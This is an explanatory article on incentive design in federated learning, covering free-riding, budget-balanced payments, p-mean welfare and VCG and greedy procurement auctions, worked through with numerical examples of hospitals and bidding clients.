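# Maximising social welfare in federated learning: auctions, budget-balanced payments and the search for equilibrium

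## What is federated learning, and why do its participants contribute too little?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them handing over their data. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals, banks or drug companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the altered copy to a coordinating server, which merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where much of what people type and photograph is useful for training but private. Hospitals and banks often can't pool their records because of the law or a duty of confidentiality.

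A client that takes part in federated learning spends computing time and bandwidth, may have to collect or label data, and gives up a little privacy. The finished model benefits everyone who receives it, regardless of how much they contributed. A client that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to contribute less than would be best for the group, and may contribute nothing.

### One round of federated averaging

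The standard training method, federated averaging, proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current weights of the model, the numbers that training adjusts. Each chosen client then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data: it takes a small batch of examples, works out which change in the weights would reduce the error on that batch, makes a small change in that direction and moves on to the next batch, often going through its whole dataset several times. It sends the new weights to the server. The server averages what comes back, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples, and the next round starts from the average. If client k holds n_k of the n examples and returns weights w_k, the new model is

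w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

So if one hospital trains on 300 scans and another on 100, the first hospital's weights make up three quarters of the average.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. When the two started from different random weights, their average was far worse than either. When they started from the same weights, the average did better than either on the full training set. Federated averaging meets this condition because clients start every round from a shared model. Because clients train for longer between rounds, the method also needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than one in which they send back a single gradient step each time.

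The server never sees the clients' data, so a client can cheat by returning the model it has just received, perhaps with a little noise added, and passing it off as an update. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes several such tricks and notes that training usually still converges, but to a worse model. Keeping the data with the client doesn't fully protect privacy either. McMahan and colleagues point out that with some simple text models, a client's update reveals exactly which words the user typed.

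### Who owns the model

Two rather different arrangements go by the same name. In the cross-device setting the clients are phones or other small machines, as when Google trains the Gboard keyboard. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give populations of up to ten billion devices, of which 5% or more can be expected to drop out in the middle of a round, and most devices take part only once in training a given model. In the cross-silo setting the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them, and almost always available. (*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts the upper end in the hundreds.)

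Incentives depend more on who owns the model than on the size of the federation, a point Tang and Wong make in *An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. In the cross-device setting, the company that runs the server also owns the model, and the phones have no claim on it. The company is buying work, so a natural tool is a reverse auction, in which clients name their price for a training job and the cheaper bids win. In the cross-silo setting, a third party usually runs the server and the member organisations own the model. The third party has no reason to pay anyone, so money can only move among the members, from those who gain a lot or do little to those who carry the costs.

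Tang and Wong treat the contributions of a consortium's members as a public good, which, like a radio broadcast, everyone can use without using it up and nobody can be kept from using. They conclude that auctions, contracts and posted prices, which economists designed for private goods, do not carry over to such a consortium. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, assume instead that a client that stays out gets nothing from the others' data and has to train alone. Both assumptions can hold in the same consortium. A hospital that never joins gets no model, while one that joins and trains on very little data gets the full model, unless the members have agreed on a rule against that.

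### Two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals, A and B, train a model together. Each hospital's contribution is the number of samples it supplies, and S is the total contribution. The model is worth 2√S units of money to each hospital, and each sample costs the hospital that supplies it 1 unit.

A client's payoff is what the trained model is worth to it before costs and payments. With four samples in total, each hospital's payoff is 4. Its utility is the payoff minus its own cost, plus any payment it receives or minus any payment it makes. If each hospital supplied two of the four samples and no money changed hands, each would have a utility of 4 − 2 = 2. In the notation of Alkarmi and colleagues, client i has utility

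u_i(s) = a_i(s) − c_i(s_i) + p_i(s)

where s lists everybody's contributions, a_i is the payoff, c_i the cost and p_i the payment, negative if the client pays. Social welfare is the sum of all parties' utilities, here 2 + 2 = 4. A payment from one hospital to the other lowers one utility by as much as it raises the other, so it leaves social welfare alone.

If each hospital considers only its own payoff and costs, the two will supply one sample between them. One more sample is worth roughly 1/√S to hospital A, because its payoff 2√S grows at that rate. A therefore adds samples as long as 1/√S is above the cost of 1, and stops at S = 1. The same is true of hospital B. Welfare is then 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Any split of the sample between them, including one hospital supplying all of it, is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no client gains by changing its own choice alone.

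But one more sample is worth 1/√S to each of A and B, so their combined welfare rises until 2/√S = 1. This gives S = 4 and a welfare of 4 + 4 − 4 = 4.

| | Samples in each model | Payoff per hospital | Total cost | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone on its own data | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared model, each chooses for itself | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shared model, best for both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

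The first two rows show that federation makes the hospitals better off, but the model is no better than what each could have trained alone. They gain only because each pays for one sample instead of two.

They could promise each other two samples each. But if B keeps the promise and A supplies nothing, A gets a utility of 2√2 ≈ 2.83 from the model trained on B's samples, more than the 2 it would get by keeping the promise. B is left with 2.83 − 2 = 0.83, less than the 1 it could have had by training alone. Economists call A's behaviour free-riding.

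The welfare loss grows fast as more hospitals join. Each hospital considers only its own gain, however many others benefit, so with n such hospitals the total stays at one sample and welfare is 2n − 1. The best total is n² samples, which gives a welfare of n². With ten hospitals, welfare is 19 when it could be 100.

### Samuelson's condition and free-riding

The rule behind the example holds for public goods in general. At the best level of provision, the beneficiaries' marginal payoffs add up to the marginal cost. The rule is named after the economist Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1954 and traced the theory back to earlier Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. A selfish client contributes only until its own marginal payoff equals its marginal cost, ignoring the payoffs to others. It therefore contributes too little, and the size of the shortfall depends on how much its data are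 worth to everyone else.

Whether a client contributes too little depends on how its data affect the others. Alkarmi and colleagues give every pair of clients a weight for how useful one client's data are to the other. If a hospital's data are no use to anyone else, its selfish choice is also the efficient one. If its data harm the others, for instance because it follows a different clinical protocol or adds a lot of noise to protect its patients, a selfish hospital ignores that harm and contributes too much. Contributing too little is the usual case, but this assumes that more data help all or most of the members.

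When costs differ, free-riding becomes extreme. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, study clients who value accuracy equally and draw interchangeable samples from the same source, but whose fixed costs per sample differ. They prove that when everyone receives the model trained on the pooled data, only the client with the lowest cost contributes, and it contributes exactly what it would have collected alone. As in the hospital argument, once that client stops, another sample is worth no more than it would cost that client to collect, and therefore less than it would cost anyone else.

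They illustrate this with a law requiring the developers of self-driving cars to share their driving data. Each developer would collect less, counting on the others, and would end up training on about as much data as before. The same theorem implies that if a problem is too expensive for any single client to attempt, nobody will collect data for it in a federation either, although sharing costs that no one can bear alone is one of the main reasons to federate.

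Chen, Hu and Jiang (2022), in *Social Welfare Maximization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their game, an organisation's contribution is the number of rounds in which it actually trains. They show that if training alone would lose an organisation money, its best choice is zero rounds whatever the others do. If every organisation chooses zero, no model is produced, but each still incurs the fixed cost of communicating with the server, so total utility is negative and the members would have been better off not starting. The proof assumes that full participation would benefit the group as a whole, which seems reasonable for a consortium that has already formed.

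I both results depend on a special feature, namely that the clients' payoffs depend on a single total.

 Where a client values its own data more than other people's, several clients can contribute at once and the shortfall is milder.

### What a payment scheme has to satisfy

Payments can change what a selfish client finds worthwhile. Suppose hospital A supplies all four samples because B has no patients to spare. Without payments, A has a utility of 4 − 4 = 0 and B has 4. If B pays A 2, each ends up with 2. This payment has budget balance, one of the standard properties by which economists judge payment schemes. It means that what the participants pay and receive adds up to zero, so the scheme needs no outside money and has none left over. Alkarmi and colleagues also define a weak form, in which the participants may pay in more than they get out. In the survey *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated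 Learning*, Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use the term differently, to mean that a buyer's total payments stay within a given budget. That meaning suits the cross-device setting, where there is a buyer.

Individual rationality means that no client is worse off taking part than staying out. Papers differ on what staying out is worth. Tu and colleagues require only that a participant's utility not be negative. Alkarmi and colleagues compare it with what the client could get by training alone, which for either hospital is 2 − 1 = 1. If A supplies four samples and receives nothing, its utility is 0, which meets the first condition but not the second. The second condition is the one that predicts whether A will leave.

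A scheme is strategy-proof, or truthful, if each participant does best by reporting its private information honestly, whatever the others do. Truthfulness matters because the server usually doesn't know what the model is worth to each client. Suppose it asks the hospitals, picks the number of samples that maximises welfare according to their answers, and splits the cost in proportion to the values they report, so that the budget balances. If both are honest, the total is four samples, and each hospital pays 2 and has a utility of 2. If B instead claims that the model is worth only √S to it, half the true value, the server settles on 2.25 samples and charges B a third of the cost, 0.75. The model is really worth 3 to B, so lying raises its utility to 2.25, while A's falls to 1.5 and total welfare drops from 4 to 3.75.

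### Why accuracy is concave, and what the models leave out

Nearly all of this literature assumes that the payoff is concave in the amount of data, meaning that each further sample adds less than the one before. *Incentives in Federated Learning*, by Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues, gives three reasons. In statistical learning theory, the guaranteed accuracy falls short of the best attainable by an amount roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving the shortfall takes about four times the data. In measurements on language models, the error falls as a power of the dataset size, which also gives a concave curve. And where a client gains from a case only the first time anyone samples it, later samples add less because more of them repeat cases already covered.

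The guarantee is only a lower limit on accuracy, so treating it as the payoff is a modelling choice. Concavity is plausible, and it is also convenient because a Nash equilibrium may not exist without it. The hospitals' 2√S has diminishing returns, as real accuracy does, but unlike real accuracy it has no upper limit.

The assumption looks weakest for small datasets. Karimireddy and colleagues observe that ten data points are worth nothing to a maker of self-driving cars, which must first pass safety regulation and recover its fixed costs. They model this with a minimum viable dataset, below which the payoff is zero. They also acknowledge that their framework treats all of a client's samples as equal in value and cost, assumes that the payoff function is common knowledge, and ignores privacy and the need to keep data local. Keeping data local leads directly to the problem of fake data, because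 a server that cannot see the data has to verify them some other way.

The hospital example also leaves out competition. Avent and colleagues note that members of a consortium may be business rivals who worry that their data will improve a competitor's model. Hospital A doesn't care how good B's model is, but a bank might care about a rival's.

Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on such projects about what holds them up. Ten worked for companies that provide the platforms and only four for client organisations, so the view is mostly that of the suppliers. All 21 described projects that run on legal contracts, which settle what data each member brings, who may use the model and what happens to a member that breaks the terms. Economists' incentive mechanisms exist, but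 neither clients nor platforms actively consider them. Members are usually of similar size, contribute roughly equal amounts and all receive the final model. One reason for this similarity is that the client with the least data stands to gain the most from a shared model, which larger clients resent.

Such a contract works well for two identical hospitals, since an enforceable promise of two samples each gives the full welfare of 4. It does badly when the members differ. If a sample costs B 2 instead of 1, the best contract with equal contributions yields a welfare of about 2.67, less than the 3 they would reach with A supplying one sample and B free-riding. With payments, A could do all the collecting and welfare would reach 4. Practitioners' indifference to payments may therefore be better evidence about the consortia that have formed so far than about those that haven't.

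### Different sums under one name

Papers use "social welfare", or closely related terms, for different quantities. Tang and Wong, Chen and colleagues, and Alkarmi and colleagues all add up payoffs minus costs over the clients. (Tang and Wong call the payoff "utility" and the utility "payoff".) Common training methods such as federated averaging maximise some weighted sum of the clients' accuracies, and Murhekar and colleagues object that this ignores what the data cost. For the two hospitals, it would mean maximising 4√S, which has no maximum because it keeps growing as data is added.

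When the server is a buyer, its own utility can be included in welfare or left out. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya include it, defining collective welfare as the combined utilities of everyone in the auction. Suppose a company values a model at 10 and pays phone owners 6 for work that costs them 4. Welfare is then 10 − 4 = 6, of which the company gets 4 and the owners 2. Counting only the owners gives 2, which would rise to 5 if the company paid 9 for the same work, so a total that leaves out the buyer mostly reflects how much the buyer pays.

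Other papers replace the sum of utilities with a different objective. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), each client needs to reach a set accuracy, and an outcome is more efficient the fewer samples the clients use in total. For the two hospitals, by contrast, the best outcome takes four times as much data as the equilibrium. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) defines "social welfare" as a loss function that the designer chooses and then minimises over the set of Nash equilibria. For the hospitals, a loss that penalises lopsided contributions would select the equilibrium in which each supplies half a sample. That is fairer than leaving it all to one of them, but the total is still one sample and the sum of utilities is still 3, as in every equilibrium of that game. Murhekar and colleagues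 still use utilities but combine them with a generalised average, p-mean welfare, which can give more weight to the worst-off clients.

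## What does the p in p-mean welfare change?

All the equilibria of the hospital game have a social welfare of 3, but the hospitals would not be indifferent between them. If each supplies half a sample, both have a utility of 1.5. If A supplies the whole sample, A has 1 and B has 2. Social welfare cannot distinguish these outcomes because it only adds up the utilities. p-mean welfare is a family of averages that can, and the number p sets how much weight a gain to a badly off client gets relative to the same gain to a well-off one.

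For n clients with utilities u_1 to u_n, the score is

W_p(u) = ((1/n) Σ u_i^p)^(1/p), for p up to 1

The p-mean raises each utility to the power p, averages the results, then takes the pth root. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which is social welfare divided by the number of clients. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the p-mean approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the utilities. Economists use that value at p = 0 and call it Nash welfare, after John Nash, whose 1950 theory of bargaining picks the outcome with the largest product of gains. (Nash equilibrium is a separate idea of his.) As p tends to minus infinity, the p-mean approaches the utility of the worst-off client, which is called egalitarian welfare.

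| Samples from A and B | Utilities | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p → 0 | p = −1 | p → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two equilibria score the same at p = 1. Below that, the even one scores higher, by a margin that grows as p falls. The case where A supplies four samples unpaid has the highest possible social welfare, but once p drops below about 0.7 it scores lower than the even equilibrium, which has a quarter as much data.

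This happens because a little extra utility for client i raises the score in proportion to (1/u_i)^(1−p). If A has utility 1 and B has utility 2, a small gain to A counts 2^(1−p) times as much as the same gain to B. The two gains count equally at p = 1, but A's counts twice as much at p = 0, four times as much at p = −1 and about a thousand times as much at p = −9.

### The axioms behind the family

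Many welfare measures favour the worse off, and the case for p-mean welfare rests on a short list of conditions. In *Uniform Welfare Guarantees Under Identical Subadditive Valuations* (2020), Barman and Sundaram credit the result to the economist Hervé Moulin. A compact version appears in *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization*, by Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026). If one client gains and nobody loses, the score must rise. Small changes in utility must not make it jump. If all utilities double, it must double too. Finally, clients whom a decision does not affect must not influence it. If a third hospital, C, has the same utility under two plans, the choice between them cannot depend on how well off C is.

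Any score that meets these four conditions is a power average, possibly with more weight on some clients than others. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) adds that it must not matter which client holds which utility, and that the score must be 1 when everyone has a utility of 1. Together, these two conditions fix each client's weight at 1/n, where n is the number of clients.

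The limit on p comes from the Pigou-Dalton principle. It requires that the score not fall when some utility moves from a better-off client to a worse-off one, if the total stays the same and the two end up closer together. Going from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5) is such a move, but with p = 2 the score would drop from 1.58 to 1.5. A power average satisfies the principle only if p is at most 1. Yang and colleagues use a strict version, in which the move must raise the score, and that excludes p = 1 as well.

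The condition about unaffected clients does the most to narrow the choice to power averages, and it is also the easiest to doubt. It rules nothing out when there are only two clients. For the two hospitals, the average minus a quarter of the gap between them meets every other condition but is not a power average. With three or more clients the condition rules out such scores, so anyone who objects to the gap between the best and worst off in itself has a reason to reject it.

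The axioms do not determine p either. Yang and colleagues leave that choice to whoever runs the system and allow it to differ between uses of the same platform. A low p does not guarantee every kind of fairness. *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* (2026) concerns the division of indivisible goods, where a common standard is that nobody should envy another's share after any single item is removed from it. For every fixed p up to 1 other than 0, there are cases in which the division with the highest p-mean misses that standard by an arbitrarily large margin. The survey *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2025) lists seven notions of fairness, one of which is reward in proportion to contribution. No value of p captures this notion, because the formula depends only on utilities. These include a client's costs but give no further credit for its contribution.

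### When clients can pay each other

How much p matters depends on whether clients can transfer money to one another. In an example from Murhekar and colleagues, two clients each value a model trained on S samples at 8 − 1/S, and a sample costs the first client 5 and the second 4. In equilibrium the second client supplies 0.5 samples and the first supplies nothing, which gives the first a utility of 6 and the second a utility of 4, with a product of 24. They note that the product rises to about 25.2 if the first client supplies 0.2 samples and the second 0.4.

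That plan does not maximise the total, which peaks at 10.34 when the second client, whose collection cost is lower, supplies about 0.71 samples alone. Utilities are then 6.59 and 3.76, and their product is only 24.7. So without payments, welfare at p = 1 is highest when the second client does all the work, while Nash welfare is highest when the first client does a third of it. If the first client pays the second 1.41, both end up with 5.17, and the product is 26.7, higher than in either plan without payments.

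The same thing happens whenever clients value everything in money and can make any payments they like. For given contributions, payments can divide the total welfare T in any way, but the average utility is always T/n. Cousins proves that a power average never falls as p rises, and that it strictly rises if the utilities differ. For every p below 1, the score is therefore T/n if all utilities are equal and lower otherwise, so the best plan is to choose the contributions that maximise T and split T equally. At p = 1 the best contributions are the same, but any split will do.

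*Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a similar point with two players. When many outcomes share the highest total utility, the one with the highest Nash welfare gives both players the same utility.

So p matters only when something limits the payments: a client short of cash, a consortium whose members refuse to pay each other, or a rule that fixes payments by formula. Whether one payment scheme maximises every p-mean at once, as Murhekar and colleagues claim, therefore depends on which payments they allow in the outcomes they compare it with.

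Even without money, a single outcome can do approximately well for every p. Barman and Sundaram study how to divide goods among people who all value them alike, and who never value two bundles together at more than the sum of their separate values. Their algorithm finds one division that achieves at least a fortieth of the best possible score for each p up to 1. This guarantee is weak, but it covers both average welfare and the welfare of the worst-off person.

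### Where zero is, and what a unit is

Utilities must not be negative. If two clients each have a utility of −2, their Nash welfare is √(−2 × −2) = 2, the same as in the best outcome for the hospitals. At p = 0.5, the formula requires the square root of a negative number. Negative utilities occur in federated learning, as in Chen and colleagues' consortium where nobody trains.

One fix is to keep utilities positive by setting a floor above zero. *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (2026) does this when it uses power averages to choose the inputs for a model that serves several populations. The result depends on the floor. When A supplies four samples unpaid, a floor of 0.01 gives a Nash welfare of 0.2, and a floor of 0.1 gives 0.63.

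Another repair is to add a constant. Murhekar and colleagues give each client a budget, so its utility is payoff minus cost plus that budget. Each client gets the budget whatever it does, so its best choice and the equilibria stay the same, but the ranking of outcomes can change. Without a budget, Nash welfare ranks the even equilibrium, at (1.5, 1.5), far above the case where A supplies four samples unpaid, at (0, 4). With a budget of 10 for each hospital, the utilities become (11.5, 11.5) and (10, 14), with scores of 11.5 and 11.83. The ranking reverses once the budget exceeds 2.25. Cousins shows that every p-mean with a finite p, minus the constant, approaches the plain average as the constant grows. A large enough budget therefore removes the concern for the worse off, even though p has not changed.

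This may be desirable if the budgets are real wealth, since a loss of 1 matters less to a rich hospital, but it is an unintended side effect if the budgets are only there to keep the numbers positive.

The choice of zero also decides whether clients would accept the "fair" outcome. Suppose the model is worth 6√S to hospital A and 2√S to B, and a sample still costs 1. Together they do best with 16 samples, which gives a welfare of 32 − 16 = 16. An equal split gives each of them 8, but A could train alone on 9 samples and have 18 − 9 = 9, so A would leave. The *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) suggest that it may make more sense to compare gains than final levels when people start from very different positions. Training alone gives A 9 and B 1, so cooperation adds 6. Splitting that gain equally leaves A with 12 and B with 4, so both would stay. This is close to Nash's original bargaining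 solution, which counts only what each side gains over having no deal.

Units cause a similar problem. Suppose B reports its utility in a currency worth a tenth of A's, so that all its figures are ten times as large. The utilities become (1.5, 15) in the even equilibrium, (1, 20) when A supplies the sample and (2, 10) when B does. The average is now highest when A supplies the sample, while the worst-off score is highest when B does. Only Nash welfare is still highest in the even equilibrium, because multiplying one client's utility by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves their order unchanged. *Fair and Efficient Allocations under Subadditive Valuations* (2020) notes that p-means with other values of p lack this property. A consortium that uses them has to put everyone's utility on one scale, which is hard when one member gains revenue and another gains better diagnoses.

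Nash welfare is hard to measure when a party's utility is near zero. In an example from Cousins, one party always has a utility of 1 and the other has a utility of 1 with some small probability and otherwise 0. If that probability falls from one in a hundred to zero, Nash welfare falls from 0.1 to 0, while the average barely changes, from 0.505 to 0.5. But when the probability is one in a hundred, it takes about 300 observations to be 95% sure of seeing even one success, and a client with a small test set won't have that many.

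### The missing 1/n

Some papers leave out the 1/n, which multiplies every score by n^(1/p). Murhekar and colleagues include it when they introduce p-mean welfare but drop it in their main theorem. The theorem is unaffected, because the ranking stays the same for a fixed p and a fixed number of clients, but scores at different p are no longer comparable. Two hospitals with 1.5 each score 1.5 at every p with the 1/n. Without it they score 3 at p = 1, 6 at p = 0.5 and 48 at p = 0.2. For ten clients at p = 0.2 the factor is 100,000. A true p-mean never rises as p falls, so a table in which scores climb steeply towards p = 0 almost certainly leaves out the 1/n.

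### Fair training is a different problem

A separate line of work applies similar formulas to the model's errors. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) proposes q-fair federated learning (q-FFL). Ordinary federated training minimises a weighted sum of the clients' losses, which measure how badly the model does on each client's data. q-FFL raises each loss to the power q + 1 before summing. This multiplies each client's weight in training by its loss to the power q, so at q = 2, doubling a client's loss quadruples its weight. q-FFL is the same as ordinary training at q = 0, and at very large q only the client with the highest loss counts. In the paper's experiments, q-FFL cut the variance of accuracy across clients by 45% on average, with the same average accuracy.

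Zhang and colleagues match these methods to members of the welfare family. Federated averaging corresponds to the average, a 2019 method called agnostic federated learning to the worst off, and their own PropFair to Nash welfare. The match is loose because a loss is something to minimise, so PropFair gets a utility by subtracting the loss from a constant M. Whoever trains the model must choose M, which has the same effect as the budget. For example, suppose one model has losses of 0.1 and 0.9 for two clients, and another has a loss of 0.55 for both. The second has the higher Nash welfare with M = 1, but the first does with M = 10. Cousins concludes that there is no neutral way to turn losses into utilities, and proposes directly minimising a power average of the losses with an exponent of at least 1.

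The comparability problem also applies to losses. If a hospital with an old scanner cannot get its loss below 0.4, a model with equal losses for everyone must give every hospital a loss of at least 0.4, including those that could have had 0.1. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, therefore compare each client's loss with the lowest it could reach using only its own data, and penalise differences in that gap. This is like measuring A's utility relative to what A could get alone. They also find that too large a penalty worsens overall performance without helping the worst-served clients.

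All of these methods assume that clients have already contributed all their data, whatever it cost them. The two hospitals have the same loss on the shared model, so q-FFL weights them equally at any q. It trains the same model whether A supplied the one sample or each supplied half, and it cannot bring in the other three samples that the best outcome needs. It may also give clients a new reason to misbehave. In the algorithm of Li and colleagues, each client computes its own loss and uses it to scale its update, so a client that overstates its loss pulls the model towards its own data.

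## How do auctions choose and pay clients, and how close do they come to maximum welfare?

A company that wants more data for its model has to reward the clients that supply it, usually through a reverse auction, also called a procurement auction. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya list this as the most common type of auction in federated learning.

*Toward an Automated Auction Framework for Wireless Federated Learning Services Market* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an auction in which the server first announces the training job and the rules for choosing winners. Each client works out what the job would cost it in data collection, computing and transmission, then sends a bid. Bids usually contain more than a price, and in this auction they also state how many samples the client has, how unusual its data are and which radio channels it needs. The server chooses the winners, sets their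 payments and pays them after they have trained the model over many rounds. Losers receive nothing and have no costs.

Social welfare, including the server's utility, is the model's value to the server minus the clients' cost of doing the work, so it depends only on which clients the server hires. Payments matter because only the clients know their costs, and the server can't choose the best set of clients unless they report those costs honestly.

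### The VCG rule with four clients

Suppose four clients have costs of 2, 3, 5 and 8. The server values each client it hires at 10 and can hire at most two. Hiring clients 1 and 2 maximises welfare, at 20 − 5 = 15.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the set of clients with the highest welfare according to the bids, and pays each winner the amount by which its presence increases the total welfare of everyone else, including the server. With client 1, that total is 20 − 3 = 17, the server's value minus client 2's cost. Without client 1, the server would hire clients 2 and 3, and the total would be 20 − 8 = 12. Client 1 therefore receives 17 − 12 = 5. By the same calculation, client 2 receives 18 − 13 = 5.

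Client 1's own bid appears in neither of its two totals, so changing the bid can affect whether the client wins but not how much it is paid if it does.

| Bid | Winners | Payment to the bidder | Bidder's utility | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 (cost 2) bids 2 | 1 and 2 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Client 1 bids 4 | 1 and 2 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Client 1 bids 6 | 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Client 3 (cost 5) bids 5 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
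| Client 3 bids 2.5 | 1 and 3 | 3 | −2 | 13 |

Client 1 gains nothing by bidding above its cost and may lose the job. Client 3 could win the job by bidding below its cost, but the payment would be less than that cost. If the server paid each winner its own bid, client 1 would do best to bid just under 5, but it would have to guess that limit. If it guessed 6, client 3 would get the job.

To get honest bids, the server pays 10 for work that costs 5. It keeps 10 of the 15 in welfare, and the two winners get 3 and 2. *Procurement Auctions via Approximately Optimal Submodular Optimization* (Deng, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves that VCG always reaches maximum welfare in procurement auctions where a seller adds no more value by joining later than by joining earlier. In these auctions VCG is also truthful, never leaves an honest seller with a loss, and never makes the buyer pay more than the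 purchase is worth. The last property depends on having a single buyer whose value the mechanism already knows. If buyers also bid, or the clients own the model themselves, VCG can need outside money.

### When the best set of clients is hard to find

Real bids come with conditions, so the server can't simply sort them as it does the four numbers in the example. In the auction of Jiao and colleagues, a client gets all the channels it asked for or none, and two clients that want the same channel can't both win. In *An Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning in Wireless Cellular network* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2020), clients ask for radio sub-channels and antennas at a base station that has a limited supply of both. In *A Truthful Procurement Auction for Incentivizing Heterogeneous Clients in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2021), a client offers to train for a few rounds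 within a certain period, and the server needs enough clients in every round.

In all three auctions, finding the best set of winners is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every case in a manageable time as the number of clients grows. VCG has to find the best set once with all the clients, and then once more for each winner, with that winner left out.

NP-hardness concerns large and awkward cases, so a small auction could probably run VCG as it stands. Le and colleagues solved their own problem exactly for up to 50 clients, as a benchmark for their method. Deng and colleagues call VCG computationally prohibitive for the thousands of sellers they have in mind.

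The server can't save time by combining VCG payments with a quick, approximate selection rule. Suppose it has 10 channels and again values each client at 10. Client X needs six channels and has a cost of 3. Clients Y and Z need five channels each and have costs of 5. A quick rule ranks clients by value minus cost, divided by the number of channels they need, which gives 7/6 for X and 1 for Y and Z. The server hires X, which leaves too few channels for Y or Z, and gets a welfare of 7. Hiring Y and Z would have given 10.

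The VCG formula then pays X the others' total with X hired (10) minus their total without X (also 10), so X receives nothing for work that cost it 3. Had X claimed a cost of 6, it would have lost the auction and been better off. This can't happen with exact selection, because a client wins only if hiring it raises the total. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* runs into the same problem when the server must decide how many samples each client should contribute.

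### Greedy selection with critical payments

The standard remedy keeps the quick selection but changes the payments. It has two conditions, which Jiao and colleagues take from earlier work on auctions. The selection must be monotone, meaning that a client that wins with some bid also wins with any lower bid if the others' bids stay the same. Each winner must also receive its critical payment, the highest bid that would still have won.

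Monotone selection and threshold payments together make it optimal for each client to bid its true cost. Because selection is monotone, each client faces a threshold that depends only on the others' bids. If it bids below the threshold, it wins and is paid the threshold, and if it bids above, it loses. A client that bids its true cost therefore wins when the threshold exceeds that cost and loses when the payment would not cover it.

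The quick rule in the example is monotone, because a lower bid moves a client up the ranking. X stays ahead of Y and Z as long as it bids no more than 4, so the server pays it 4 and X has a utility of 1. X can no longer gain by lying, but welfare is still 7 instead of 10. In the four-client auction, where sorting the bids gives the best set, the critical payment is 5, the same as under VCG. The proofs in *CARE* (2025), an auction for buyers with limited budgets in which some clients are incompatible, also depend on showing that a winner that lowers its bid still wins.

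Truthfulness in this sense covers only what clients report in their bids, so a client can bid truthfully, win, and still send back a fake update. Jiao and colleagues assume that the winners train honestly on their real data.

### An auction for clients that share channels

Jiao and colleagues describe what the server is buying in unusual detail. In their auction, the model's value depends on the total number of samples and on the average distance between the clients' data and the population's mix of labels. They measure a client's distance by adding up, over all labels, the gap between the label's share in the client's data and its share in the population. For handwritten digits, a client that holds only four of the ten digits, in equal numbers, has a distance of 1.2, which is the largest they accept. They trained models with two clients and fitted a curve to the accuracy. On that curve,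 as the amount of data grows, accuracy approaches 96% if every client's data match the population's mix, but only 47% if the average distance is 1.2.

The greedy auction sorts the clients into ten groups by this distance and takes the groups in random order. Within a group, the server repeatedly adds the client with the largest welfare gain divided by the number of clients it would block by taking their channels. It stops when no remaining client would raise welfare. To find a winner's critical payment, the server repeats the selection without that client and looks for the highest bid with which the client would still have won.

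The proof of truthfulness is more convincing for prices than for data. Jiao and colleagues assume that clients can't claim better data than they have, because that would be sabotage, and argue that the grouping removes any reason to misreport the distance. But a client may gain by claiming worse data. Suppose two clients in the same group want the same channel and the stronger one always wins. If the weaker one claims slightly more unusual data, it moves to the next group. Half the time the server reaches that group first, so the weaker client wins the channel.

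The grouping also lowers welfare. When the server scores a client, it assumes that everyone hired so far has the same distance as that client's group, so the score leaves out how a client with unusual data worsens the average.

Jiao and colleagues therefore also built an auction in which neural networks score the clients. One network processes the graph of which clients block which others. Another, trained by reinforcement learning on 5,000 simulated auctions, estimates how much welfare each hire will bring, including from the later hires it still allows. By design, a client's score falls as its bid rises, whatever weights training produces, so the selection is monotone, and critical payments make the auction truthful.

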